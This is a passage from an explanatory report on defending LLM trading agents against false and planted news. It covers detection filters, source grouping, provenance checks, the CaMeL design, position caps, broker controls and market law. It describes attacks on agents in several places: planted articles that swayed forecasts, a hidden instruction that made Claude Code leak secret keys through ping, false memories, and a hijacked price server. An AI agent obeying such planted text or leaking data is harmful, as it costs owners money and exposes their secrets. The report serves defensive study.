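The argument applies only to filters that read one item by itself, before anyone has verified it. It does not cover filters that compare the item with other sources, check where it came from, or use market data, as the price-history safeguard tested on the Bitcoin agent does. Wang and Saxena did not test a text-only filter on real news. Their evidence is the small wording experiment, in which false reports relied on named sources and urgent language that genuine breaking news also contains. The overlap between false and genuine reports in a real feed is therefore still unmeasured.

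### Most alarms would be false

False reports are probably a small part of what an agent reads, which makes even a good filter's alarms unreliable. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 items, of which five are false. A filter catches 90% of the false items and wrongly blocks 5% of the genuine ones:

- False items blocked: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- Genuine items blocked: 995 × 0.05 = 49.75
- Total alarms: about 54

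Only four or five of the 54 alarms, about 8%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the filter would have to block at most about 0.45% of genuine items while still catching 90% of the false ones.

Most filters give each item a score and block it if the score passes a threshold. The table shows how a hypothetical filter would handle the same 1,000 items at three different thresholds.

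| Setting | False items caught | Genuine items blocked | Alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 98% | 20% | 204 | 4.9 |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 54 | 4.5 |
| Lenient | 60% | 0.5% | 8 | 3.0 |

This filter can catch 98% of false items at one setting and block as little as 0.5% of genuine news at another, but no single setting does both. A seller could truthfully advertise both figures without mentioning that they come from different settings. Filters can be compared fairly only at the same false-positive rate, so a claim about attack success means little unless it includes that rate. Wang and Saxena recommend publishing the whole curve of attack success against false positives.

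The genuine news used to test a filter must also be realistic. Wang and Saxena propose using the ordinary news from their control runs, which would include few shocking reports, so a filter that blocked all such reports would look almost harmless. Filters need to be tested on genuine reports of arrests, takeovers and bankruptcies, read at the moment the news became public.

Their suggested benchmark for a text-only filter is also puzzling. They would consider the filter a material improvement on their aggregator team if it halved attack success while blocking at most 5% of genuine news. If this means halving the unprotected agent's 61.7%, about 31% of attacks would still succeed, compared with 9.5% for the aggregator, which had almost no false positives.

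### Why copies of one story are not independent sources

Looking for other reports of the same rumour can help where text-only filters fall short, but only if the reports are independent. Suppose that one in 100 rumours of a certain kind is true, and that each source is ten times as likely to report a true one as a false one. Each independent report then multiplies the odds of the rumour being true by ten. One report raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%, and three raise them to 1,000:99, or about 91%. If two of the three sources only copied the other one, the probability is still about 9%.

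*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) uses a simulation to show that counting reports instead of the original evidence can produce large errors in confidence. The simulation's rules determined which reports shared evidence, so the results do not show how often real agents make this mistake.

Lu and Zhang measured the effect of planted articles on real models. Their three forecasting systems searched 17.4 million news articles to forecast 500 questions whose answers were already known. One planted article per question moved 56% of forecasts to the other side of 50%, and five moved 69–73%. For example, five planted articles raised one system's estimate of the chance that Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%.

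Compared with balanced articles, the five planted ones shifted the probabilities by 13 to 22 percentage points. They also made the forecasts less accurate, raising the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, from 0.18 to 0.37. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the poisoned forecasts. These models were much weaker than those Robinhood now offers, and the systems made forecasts instead of trades.

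The five articles looked like separate reports, but one attacker had produced them all. Genuine news has a milder version of this problem. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the matches checked were news-agency stories, articles shared by papers with the same owner, or licensed content. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many matching articles.

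They then tested whether models treat such copies as confirmation. Four models judged 80 false claims about invented people, so they had almost no evidence except the reports. The table shows how many claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, labelled as one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
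| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Three copies of a report were far more persuasive to Llama and phi4 than one, and labelling the copies as coming from a single source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that carried the label, although it had accepted 64% of the same claims after a single unlabelled report, so it was not simply counting the sources correctly. It also rejected true claims that carried the label, so a trading agent that reacted this way would ignore genuine news agency reports.

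*Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) found a much smaller effect from adding publishers. Agents wrongly treated a false claim as verified in 45 of 60 cases when one publisher presented three reports, and in 47 of 60 when the reports came from different publishers. The results are compatible because copies matter most when a model doubts a single report. These agents already believed most of the claims, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did after one report, so extra publishers could change few of the outcomes.

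A trading agent that required two respected outlets to agree would have accepted the false tariff headline of 2025. CNBC and Reuters both carried it, but Reuters had relied on CNBC.

### Grouping the copies

A program can group copies of the same report and show the model one from each group. Metales and colleagues' program compares articles by their five-word sequences. It recognised 92% of lightly edited copies but none of the 600 articles that language models had paraphrased.

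To catch rewrites, they measured how many names, numbers, dates and quotations in the later report are new:

N = new items in the later report ÷ all items in the later report

If the later report contains ten such items and eight already appeared in the earlier one, N is 0.2. The program treats any report with an N below 0.4 as a copy. It caught 81–91% of ordinary rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. When the attacker added invented details to the rewrites, it caught 74%.

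Metales and colleagues tested both detectors together on about 15,000 real articles into which they had inserted claims. Before grouping, phi4 accepted 57–67% of the false claims. Showing it one report per group reduced this to 9% for copies, 14% for rewrites, and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama.

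This is a large improvement, but it doesn't justify a simple rule that two groups are enough. In a simulation with ten copies of each lie, the chance that the program missed at least one copy, which then looked like a second source, was

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

An attacker could beat the rule by sending more copies. The rule also rejected half of the true claims, because the researchers had assumed that half of them came from a single source. How much this would harm a trading agent depends on how often its genuine news starts with one outlet.

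The detectors also struggle with ordinary journalism. When journalists had written their own articles from a shared source, such as a press release, the program recognised only 17% as related. If several newsrooms rewrote a false press release, their articles could therefore look like independent sources. According to Wang and Saxena, one fake press release about the technology company Emulex in 2000 cut the company's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

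Grouping copies would not catch two attackers who invent the same story separately. An attacker can also mislead an agent without making any false statements. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents drew false conclusions from accurate information, so checking each fact would have found nothing to remove. The agents accepted more than half of the rumours even when a majority vote or a judge with access to the original material made the final decision.

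### Letting each document vote

Some retrieval defences stop one document from influencing how the model reads the others. The model answers using one document, or one small group of documents, at a time, and ordinary code counts the answers. This approach can come with a mathematical guarantee, which most safeguards lack.

Suppose an agent retrieves ten articles and answers once from each. Seven answers say hold and three say sell. If an attacker replaces one article, hold can lose one vote and sell can gain one, so the lead shrinks by at most two. In general, m planted articles cannot change the result if

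v₁ − v₂ > 2m

where v₁ is the number of votes for the winning answer and v₂ is the number for the runner-up. Here the lead is four, so one planted article cannot change the decision, however persuasive it is. Two could produce a tie.

The guarantee no longer holds when the attacker supplies enough of the articles. Lu and Zhang defeated this kind of defence on their forecasters by planting a majority of the articles. In the Bitcoin test, 69% of what the agent retrieved was planted, so a vote would have offered no guarantee. A close vote is also easy to change, as it was among the three analysts in Na and colleagues' study.

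For news trading, the more serious problem is that the guarantee also prevents a few true articles from changing the result. If the agent retrieves one article reporting a chief executive's arrest and nine written before it happened, the nine will outvote the one, and the agent will react only after several more outlets have published the story. Voting therefore works better for questions with stable answers than for sudden events.

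*GuardRAG* (2026) removes duplicates, groups documents with similar meanings and discards suspicious groups. It relies on planted documents clustering more tightly than genuine ones. The researchers report much lower attack success across three datasets, with little loss of useful answers on clean material. Breaking news would be a harder test, because dozens of genuine articles about one event also form a tight cluster, and the filter could discard the most important story of the day.

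### Checking where a report came from

Provenance checks ask who published an item instead of whether it sounds true. They vary a great deal in what they prove.

| Check | What it proves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet's name in the text | Only that someone wrote the name | Any false attribution |
| Post from a known account | That someone used the account | A hijacked account |
| Publisher's digital signature | That the publisher's key signed this exact text | An honest mistake, a lie or a stolen key |
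| Filing in the SEC's database | That someone filed it with the company's credentials | A false filing or stolen credentials |

Lu and Zhang tested a list of approved publishers and bypassed it by putting an approved name on a planted article. This shows that checking the name supplied with an article offers no protection, but it doesn't rule out approved lists altogether. It would be much harder to get a planted article past a program that fetches articles directly from the publisher's own site.

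The program also needs to open a link before treating it as proof. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI Is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* found that AI-written timelines on the betting site cited Associated Press articles that did not exist. One was cited for a claim that the politician Pete Buttigieg had withdrawn from the 2028 presidential race. This kind of error can happen without an outside attacker, and a trading agent that read the timeline could mistake it for Associated Press reporting.

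A digital signature gives much stronger evidence of origin. The publisher's software calculates a short code from the article and signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single letter makes the check fail, so signatures would expose Rizvani and colleagues' altered headlines. If the signed text included the publication date, a signature could also have shown in 2008 that the United Airlines article was old.

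Wang and Saxena point out that a digital signature shows who published a message, not whether it is true. An attacker can sign a false post with their own key, so the agent must also decide whose signatures to trust. For corporate news, Wang and Saxena suggest acting only on claims that the company has confirmed, for example in a filing with an identification number in EDGAR, the SEC's public database. They add that nobody yet has the infrastructure to do this generally. EDGAR already covers formal filings, but many market-moving stories start elsewhere, and US companies usually have four business days to report a major event on EDGAR. The rule would also stop the agent from acting on true rumours and most investigative journalism.

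Checking the account isn't enough, as the SEC case shows. The false post came from the regulator's real account and concerned a decision that investors expected that week. The attacker had taken over the phone number linked to the account, which didn't have two-factor authentication. A rule that also required a matching order on the SEC's website would have screened out the post. When the real approval came the next day, the rule would have delayed the agent only briefly.

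Provenance records also make corroboration more reliable, because they can reveal that differently worded reports share an origin. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that raises its confidence in a claim only when a second source supports it through a separate chain of origin. The system correctly did not raise its confidence in any of the eight control cases, including one in which the sources shared an origin. However, the underlying sources were all high quality, and the researchers had simply labelled one link as weak, so the tests do not show how the system would handle a deliberate lie.

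### What published trading systems check

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic trading systems on their resistance to manipulated sources and other risks. None earned full credit for source protection because none described combining provenance checks with corroboration, though some may have used one or both.

Two human experts rated the systems. A language model that assessed the same systems disagreed with them on 53% of the individual judgements, so the finer distinctions depend partly on the rater. It is easier to verify that two named checks are missing than to verify a detailed score.

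The papers also do not always describe accurately what the programs do. Seven of the systems had released code, and the ratings based on that code agreed with those based on the papers in only 39 of 63 cases. Some programs did more than their papers described, and others did less. The survey did not cover commercial products, which may have better source checks. It is still relevant to ordinary users because builders copy a few of the surveyed designs, according to Wang and Saxena. The most popular of these has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

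Wang and Saxena recommend comparing separate news feeds but have not tested it. Feng's results suggest that the delay from comparing feeds would often cost little. A test that recorded the time of every report, for both genuine and false breaking news, could show how long an agent should wait for a second source and how many good trades it would miss by waiting.

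## How can the step from reading to trading be restricted?

No screen catches every false report, so some safeguards have to work after one has influenced the model's decision. Suppose a trading agent reads a false report that Acme, the invented company from earlier, has won a huge contract, and decides to buy $16,000 of its shares. The report can't cost the owner anything until that decision becomes an order, and software between the model and the broker can still block the order or make it smaller.

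### Treating the model as untrusted

An operating system blocks any action a program doesn't have permission for, so it doesn't have to rely on every program behaving well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, argues that agents need the same kind of control. The researchers assume that the model may fail at any time, and they put the security rules in separate software that checks every action the model requests.

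This software applies its rules regardless of why the model requested an action. If a rule forbids payments to unknown addresses, the software blocks such a payment whether the cause was a planted command, a false report or an ordinary mistake.

The paper draws on three older ideas from computer security. Applied to a trading agent, they would work like this:

- Separate commands from data. A news article can supply facts for a decision, but an instruction inside the article has no authority.
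- Grant the least permission. An agent that only needs to buy and sell ten large stocks gets no ability to sell short, trade options or send money.
- Control where data may flow. The software labels each piece of data with its source, and rules limit what that data can affect. A figure from an anonymous post could appear in a summary for the owner but could not set the size of an order.

The checks also have to cover every route to the account. The paper describes an attack on the coding agent Claude Code, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running ping, a network test. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file that made the agent leak secret keys through ping. Strict limits on a trading agent's order function would be just as easy to get around if the agent could also log in to the broker's website through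 a browser.

The paper examines eleven attacks on real agents and argues, in hindsight, that these principles could have prevented them. The attacks involved things like stolen data and hijacked accounts, not false market news. The paper also acknowledges that separating commands from data would not be enough, because false data can still end up in the details of a permitted action.

### CaMeL, step by step

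Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind, in 2025. Suppose the owner asks a CaMeL agent to read Acme's earnings report and buy $2,000 of Acme shares if earnings per share are above $2.00.

1. A planning model reads the owner's request and a description of the available tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program (the function names here are invented):

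```
report = get_earnings_report("Acme")
eps = extract_number(report, "earnings per share")
if eps > 2.00:
    buy("Acme", dollars=2000)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and fetches the report.
3. A separate reading model, which has no tools, reads the report and returns the one number that the program asked for.
4. The interpreter records where the number came from and compares it with $2.00.
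5. Before placing the order, the interpreter checks it against fixed rules, for example that the company and the amount both came from the owner's request.

Suppose an attacker adds a payment order to the report. The planning model never receives it. The reading model does, but it can't make payments, and the program contains no line that sends money. Even if the reading model follows the attacker's instructions, it can only return a wrong number. This protection is stronger than a filter because it doesn't depend on any model detecting the attack.

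An attacker can succeed much more easily by falsifying the earnings. Suppose real earnings were $1.60 a share, but the agent retrieves an altered report that gives them as $2.40. The reading model correctly returns 2.40, the comparison succeeds, and the $2,000 order passes every rule. A planted command to return 2.40 would have the same result. CaMeL limits both kinds of attack to changing a value in the plan, but it cannot verify that the value is true.

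Because the interpreter tracks where the number came from, the owner could set a stricter rule that allows purchases only on earnings figures from the SEC's own database. This would block the altered copy. But the rule works only for facts that have an official source, and a takeover rumour has none.

Labels also become less useful when a model combines many sources. Suppose a model summarises nine newspaper articles and one anonymous post. Nobody can yet reliably measure how much each item affected the summary, so the only safe label is one that covers all ten, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes. A rule against trading on anonymous posts would then block every order based on the summary, but allowing them would offer no protection.

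### How well does CaMeL work, and what does it cost?

The usual test is *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests in areas such as banking, travel and office work. *AutoDojo* (2026) used its tasks to test two defences, CaMeL and DRIFT, on several smaller models. In nine combinations of model and defence, AgentDojo's standard planted commands succeeded 0% to 6.4% of the time, and newly generated ones 0% to 4.4%. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, the standard commands succeeded 50.4% of the time and the new ones 34.7%.

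The agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks. When not under attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of them without a defence but only 28.1% with one of the two defences. Across the nine combinations, the completion rate ranged from 26.3% to 66.7%, so the model matters a great deal.

Scores for tasks completed during an attack need more caution than scores without an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information that the task needs. In one example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text has replaced the bill's contents. No agent could complete that task, whatever its defence, so a failure doesn't show how useful the defence is.

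Some of the lost usefulness is avoidable. The planning model writes its program before any tool has replied, so it needs a description of each tool's reply format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that agents using CaMeL did reasonably well only after researchers added these descriptions to every tool, which it considers modest, one-time work. That is fair for a price feed, which always returns the same fields. But a news article has no fixed fields, so the program still has to use the reading model to interpret the article.

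*Learning to Inject* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that committing to a fixed sequence of actions removes the flexibility that makes agents useful. In trading, how much this matters depends on the request. CaMeL is well suited to "Buy if earnings are above $2.00" but not to "Read the news every morning and buy whatever looks best", because the planning model can't name the company in advance and the program would have to let the reading model choose it from the news. The owner must then either let retrieved text determine the trade, which exposes the agent to false reports, or give up news trading.

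### Which safeguards have researchers tested on trading agents?

Owners who want their agents to trade on news need to limit the orders those agents can place. These limits don't depend on detecting false information, but there is much less evidence for them than for the attacks.

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Aggregator that combines several analysts' reports | Tested against false news on trading agents |
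| Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model | Tested in a simulated market |
| Instruction to ask the user before every transaction | Tested on simulated cryptocurrency tasks, where many attacks still succeeded |
| Plan fixed before the agent reads anything (CaMeL) | Tested on general tasks, not on trading |
| Position cap that tightens when evidence is weak | Proposed only |
| Cumulative caps, independent price checks and delays | Proposed only |
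| Separate accounts, restricted assets and order previews | Brokers offer them but report no attack tests |

Published research code offers little help with restricting trades. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena checked seven trading systems with released code and found none that enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model. The omission is less serious because none of the releases contained code for sending orders to a broker, but anyone who connects one of these systems to a real account has to add the limits too.

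### A position cap, worked through

A position cap limits how much a decision can change the account's holdings, and it is enforced outside the model. The Acme agent has $10,000 of its owner's money and $10,000 of margin, so it can buy up to $20,000 of shares. It buys $16,000 of shares because of the false report, about as much as false good news led Wang and Saxena's agent to spend in their backtest. If the shares then fall 5%, the owner loses $800.

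A cap of 10% of buying power reduces the order to $2,000. The model still treats the report as true, but the same fall now costs $100, one-eighth of the loss without the cap.

An attacker can get around this cap by repeating the attack. If eight false items each lead the agent to buy another $2,000 of Acme, it ends up with the full $16,000 position. A cumulative cap prevents this by counting all the purchases together.

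| Cap | Position after one false item | Position after eight | Loss on a 5% fall after eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16,000 | $16,000 | $800 |
| 10% for each decision | $2,000 | $16,000 | $800 |
| 10% in total | $2,000 | $2,000 | $100 |

If the cumulative cap resets every morning, the attacker needs only eight days, and Wang and Saxena planted false news for two months in their backtest. If the cap counts only the final position, false reports could make the agent buy and sell the same $2,000 of shares repeatedly, paying trading costs each time. The owner therefore needs a limit on the position that doesn't reset and another on the total value of trades in a day. If several agents share an account, both limits have to cover all of them together.

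Wang and Saxena propose tightening the cap when the evidence is weak. Separate software would give each claim a trust score between 0 and 1, based on the agent's market data, the company named and whether other sources agree. One way to write such a cap is

largest change = t × c × B

- t is the trust score.
- c is the share of buying power that the owner would risk on fully trusted evidence.
- B is the buying power.

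With c at 80% and B at $20,000, a company filing with a score of 1 would allow $16,000, while an unconfirmed post with a score of 0.125 would allow $2,000.

The scores should not come from the model that proposes the trade. In the wording experiment, a named source and urgent language were enough to make an agent accept a false report of an arrest, so they could also lead it to give that report a high score. Separate scoring software can make mistakes too. For example, it could give a false report a high score if it counted ten copies as ten sources.

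### What the cap costs when the news is true

A plain 10% cap limits trades on true reports as well as false ones, and it doesn't make the agent right more often. If the Acme contract is real and the shares rise 5%, the agent earns $100 instead of $800. A trust-scaled cap could do better, but only if true reports get higher scores than false ones when the agent has to decide. Early reports of real events often come from a single source, so the most valuable news might start with a low score.

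A cap on position changes can cost more when the agent needs to sell. Suppose the agent holds $16,000 of Acme and reads a true report of fraud, and the shares then fall another 30%. Selling everything before the fall would avoid a $4,800 loss, but under a $2,000 cap the agent could sell only $2,000 of shares and avoid $600 of that loss.

The owner could exempt sales from the cap, though false bad news could then make the agent sell the whole position. Many owners could reasonably accept that risk, it seems, because the harm from forced selling in Wang and Saxena's backtest was mostly missed profits. Short sales should still count towards the cap, because they create new risk instead of removing it.

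The usual measure of an attack is whether it changes the agent's decision, which would not show the benefit of a cap. If an agent that would have held buys $2,000 of Acme instead, the attack would still count as a success, even if the cap reduced the loss by 87.5%. Tests of order limits should therefore also report the money at risk.

### Approved lists and independent prices

An approved list restricts which assets the agent may trade and where it may send money. It is a very strong safeguard for payments, because an agent that can pay only its owner's accounts can't be tricked into paying a thief, however convincing the planted text is. Such a rule would have kept the tokens in Grok's wallet.

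A list of approved shares gives less protection, because an attacker can lie about a share on the list. It is still useful for excluding small, thinly traded companies, where forced orders move prices most and an attacker has the best chance of profiting. However, the agent must then ignore opportunities in those companies.

An independent price check compares the price the agent used with one from another source, such as the broker, and blocks the order if the two differ by more than a few percent. In the TradeTrap test, a check against the broker's quote would have stopped the agent from buying Microsoft at the hijacked server's false price of $200.

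The check protects only against false prices. The false Acme report doesn't change the share price in the agent's data, so the $16,000 order would pass. The check could also block orders during a real crash, when the owner most wants to trade, because two genuine feeds may disagree for a few seconds.

### Would half an hour's delay help?

A delay between reading a report and trading on it gives the victim of a false report time to deny it. The Associated Press corrected the 2013 tweet after five minutes. Bloomberg reported United's denial 23 minutes after the false story reached its subscribers, and a CNBC reporter relayed the White House's denial of the tariff rumour 24 minutes after prices began to rise. A 30-minute delay would have been long enough for all three corrections to arrive, but a ten-minute delay would have been long enough only for the Associated Press's.

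These cases probably make delays look better than they are. All three involved major organisations that could respond quickly and news outlets that were paying attention. A small company might not notice a false post until the next day. The software also has to check the news again when the delay ends, or the agent will make the same bad trade half an hour later.

A delay costs the owner any profit that depends on speed. Feng's results suggest this loss may be small for ordinary published news. An owner could also delay only large purchases based on unconfirmed reports and let routine orders through at once.

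### When does human approval help?

Requiring the owner's approval works best when the order looks wrong. An owner who has asked for a low-risk portfolio of large companies will probably refuse if the agent asks to send all the money to an unknown address. But when a false report of a contract makes the agent buy Acme, the request looks sensible. If the request includes the agent's reasons, the owner reads about the contract and may believe it too.

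To help reviewers catch false news, the approval screen should show where the claim came from, how old it is and whether anyone else has confirmed it. These details should come from the software that fetched the item, because the model's summary could repeat the attacker's false attribution.

People also stop reading approval requests that are almost always harmless. If an agent sends 20 orders a day and a false report causes one bad order every ten days, an owner who taps "approve" without looking is right 199 times out of 200. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes human error among its basic principles and warns that a user who doesn't understand a prompt may let a harmful action through. Asking for approval only when an order is unusually large, involves a new asset or relies on unconfirmed news would give the owner fewer requests and more reason to read each one.

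The model can also ask for confirmation itself. In the tests for *Learning to Inject*, Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which interrupted the attacks. The researchers suggest that training models to do this could be an effective defence against planted commands. But an owner can't rely on it alone, because the false memories in CrAIBench often worked even when the model was told to ask first. Approval also slows every trade, and an agent trading overnight may have to wait until its owner wakes up.

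### An emergency stop that doesn't wait for the model

A stop has to work faster than the agent trades. Wang and Saxena report that TradingAgents, an open multi-agent system, takes more than 240 seconds to reach a decision. United's shares fell from almost $12 to $3 in about three minutes in 2008, so a system that slow could start analyzing the fall as it began and not reach a decision until after it ended. Wang and Saxena estimate that even an agent that trades daily should be able to react to a market shock within about ten seconds.

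They therefore want two controls that don't rely on the model: an automatic halt that freezes orders when the market behaves abnormally, and hard limits on losses. In their simulated market, these controls prevented both the crash caused by a single false headline and the extra fall caused by agents selling into a crash that had already begun. It is encouraging that the result held across 15 variations of the simulation, but the simulated agents all sell at almost the same time, which probably makes a halt look more useful than it would be in a real market.

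Automatic stops can cause losses of their own. A stop-loss on United at $11 would have sold during the 2008 fall, possibly near $3, although the shares closed at $10.92. An attacker who can falsify prices could also trigger a halt and keep the agent from selling during a real decline. The stop should therefore use the broker's prices. The owner also has to decide in advance whether it only blocks new orders or also sells what the account holds.

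### What brokers documented in 2026

Brokers already offer some of these controls. Robinhood's main safeguard is a separate account, and an agent can trade only with the money its owner puts there, according to Robinhood's launch statement. The owner also gets a notification after every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. At first, agents could buy and sell shares but not sell short, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*. Finder, a comparison site, reports that agents can now trade options and cryptocurrency too, but can't transfer cryptocurrency out. That restriction would prevent a theft like the one from Grok's wallet.

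The separate account restricts where an agent can trade, but not what it can see. According to Robinhood's overview, a connected agent can see the account numbers, balances and transactions of all its owner's Robinhood accounts. An agent doesn't need all of this to trade in one account, and an attacker could use a planted command to try to make it send the details elsewhere.

According to Robinhood's launch statement, agents preview orders with customers "when appropriate". Customers can choose to approve every credit card purchase, but the statement describes no such setting for trades. The overview warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking. Neither document makes clear whether Robinhood's own software can hold an order for approval or the agent is only instructed to ask. Planted text can interfere with such an instruction but not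 with a separate approval step.

Interactive Brokers promised in an earlier version of its web page on AI tools that a model's trade instructions would never become orders automatically, but it changed this policy as it added autonomous trading. The newer version of the page, *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, describes an "AI Partition", a separate part of the account that holds only the cash its owner transfers in. Customers qualify for autonomous trading by passing a 12-question test or by approving at least ten of the agent's trades over two weeks. The second route is a slightly odd way to prepare customers, because those who approve enough trades no longer have to approve them.

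| | Robinhood | Interactive Brokers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Agents preview orders "when appropriate", but can trade without confirmation if the customer has told them to | Not needed for each order once the customer qualifies | Customer approves the plan once |
| Limits on trading | Money in a separate account | Cash in a separate partition; no margin, short selling or penny stocks; slower orders | Available buying power and the customer's existing trading permissions |
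| Way to stop the agent | Disconnect button | Revoke access | Instant pause or delete |

The ban on margin reduces the amount an agent can lose. An agent with $10,000 in cash that spends 80% of its buying power on a false report can buy only $8,000 of shares instead of $16,000, so a 5% fall costs $400 instead of $800. The ban on short selling would also have prevented TradeTrap's largest loss, in which an agent with a false record of its holdings kept selling shares it didn't own. Agents can still trade options in the partition, though, and an option can lose its entire value in days.

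Interactive Brokers also warns that linking an AI provider, "including browser-based and similar agents", gives it full control of the account without any limits. This is hard to reconcile with the partition described on the same page. The warning may refer to agents that log in as the customer and bypass the partition. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this kind of unguarded route.

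Public's approach is closer to CaMeL. According to its help page *Agents*, Public turns a customer's description of a strategy into a plan, which the customer approves before anything runs. Many of the available triggers are prices, technical indicators or calendar events. A false headline can't directly set off a plan that uses only these, but it could do so indirectly if other traders believed it and moved the price. Customers can also run several agents on the same positions, so a purchase limit in each plan would not cap the total. According to Public's help page on money and risk, also titled *Agents*, each agent checks the available buying power before it places an order. This prevents overspending but still allows one stock to take up the whole account.

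Coinbase offers the closest control to a position cap. Finder reports that Coinbase customers can set strict limits on trade size and spending. A limit on trade size alone would have the same weakness as the 10% cap in the Acme example, but a spending limit can restrict the total spent.

A separate account also acts as a loose cumulative cap, because the agent can't lose more than the account holds unless it can borrow or sell short. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* (2026) points out that an agent rapidly trading a volatile share could still use up the balance quickly. An owner who wants to risk at most $2,000 on false news could deposit only that much, but the agent would then have only $2,000 to invest when the news is true.

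Interactive Brokers states that revoking an agent's access doesn't automatically cancel its pending or partly filled orders. An owner who discovers that the Acme report was false should therefore disconnect the agent, cancel its open orders, and then decide what to do with any shares it has already bought.

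## What do market rules require, and who bears the loss?

Suppose a customer's trading agent acts on the false report about Acme's contract and buys 320 shares at $50, borrowing $6,000 of the $16,000 from the broker. Acme then denies the report, and the shares fall 5%. The customer loses $800 and still owes the broker $6,000. The person who published the report has probably broken the law in the United States and the European Union, but the broker may well have followed every rule.

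### When is a false report market manipulation?

In the US, the SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids untrue statements of important facts, and other deceptive schemes, in connection with buying or selling a security. The SEC must show scienter, an intent to deceive, though courts generally also accept recklessness, such as publishing a claim without caring whether it is true. A person who passes on an old article, honestly mistaking it for a new one because a website changed its date, has not committed this kind of fraud.

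The SEC can bring a case against someone who publishes false information even if they don't make money from it. In 2015, it accused a Scottish trader, James Craig, of imitating two well-known research firms on Twitter and posting false claims about two companies. One company's shares fell 28% before Nasdaq halted trading, but Craig had very little success trading the shares.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires less proof of intent. It forbids anyone from spreading information that gives false or misleading signals about a security if they knew, or should have known, that the information was false. A regulator could therefore fine someone who carelessly repeated the Acme report. The EU's crypto-asset law, MiCA, contains a similar ban.

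EU law requires most member states to criminalize market manipulation only when it is serious and intentional. For false reports, this requirement applies only if the publisher also gains a profit or other advantage for someone. Member states can set stricter rules. In some of them, an attacker who only wants an agent's owner to earn less might avoid prison but could still be fined.

### What changes when the deceived reader is a machine?

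If the false report is public, a regulator's case changes very little when a trading agent reads it instead of a person. The claim is false either way, and the SEC doesn't have to show that any particular investor relied on it. Wang and Saxena note that regulators already apply existing manipulation rules to false posts on social media.

A customer who sues the publisher has a harder task, because a private claim under Rule 10b-5 requires reliance on the false statement, and the Acme customer never saw it. US courts often presume that investors relied on the market price, which would help if the report had pushed Acme's price up before the agent bought. If the report caused the agent to buy without moving the price, the customer would have to argue that they relied on the report through their software. That argument seems reasonable for someone who set up an agent to trade on news, but it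 is largely untested for language-model agents. The customer would also have to show that Acme's shares fell because the report proved false, not because the whole market fell that day.

The law is harder to apply to attacks that work only on machines. If someone replaces letters in a headline with look-alikes, a human reader sees nothing untrue, so a case would probably depend on the ban on deceptive schemes rather than the ban on false statements. A planted command may make no claim about the market, so laws against theft or computer misuse may fit it better.

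Courts have ruled on cases where people exploited trading programs. Two Norwegian day traders noticed that a firm's pricing program moved its prices by the same amount no matter how small the trade, and used tiny trades to push prices in their favour. A court convicted them of manipulation in 2010, but Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012. In 2017, a US appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Coscia, whose software placed large orders that he intended to cancel, giving other traders and their programs a false impression of demand.

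A false report is more like Coscia's sham orders than the Norwegians' real trades, so its publisher probably couldn't escape liability by arguing that the agent shouldn't have relied on it.

In the Acme case, a person wrote the report, so a court can ask what that person intended. This would be much harder if another agent had invented the report without being told to. Hall (2026) points out in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* that securities laws often assume an identifiable human who formed an intent and stayed in control.

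### What must a broker check before an order goes out?

The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in 2010 to stop brokers from sending orders to exchanges without checking them. The EU's closest equivalent is Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which sets requirements for algorithmic trading.

| | Market Access Rule (US) | Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms bound | Brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, or give others that access | Investment firms that trade by algorithm, and firms that give clients direct access to a trading venue |
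| Limits before trading | Credit or capital limits; blocks on orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, and on duplicates | Limits on price, order value, order volume and number of messages; a cap on how often a strategy can repeat |
| Testing | Regular review of the controls, but no specific test for trading algorithms | Tests before first use and before major updates, away from live trading; a yearly self-assessment |
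| Monitoring | Immediate reports of completed trades to the broker's surveillance staff | Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds |
| Emergency stop | None named in the rule | Ability to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately |

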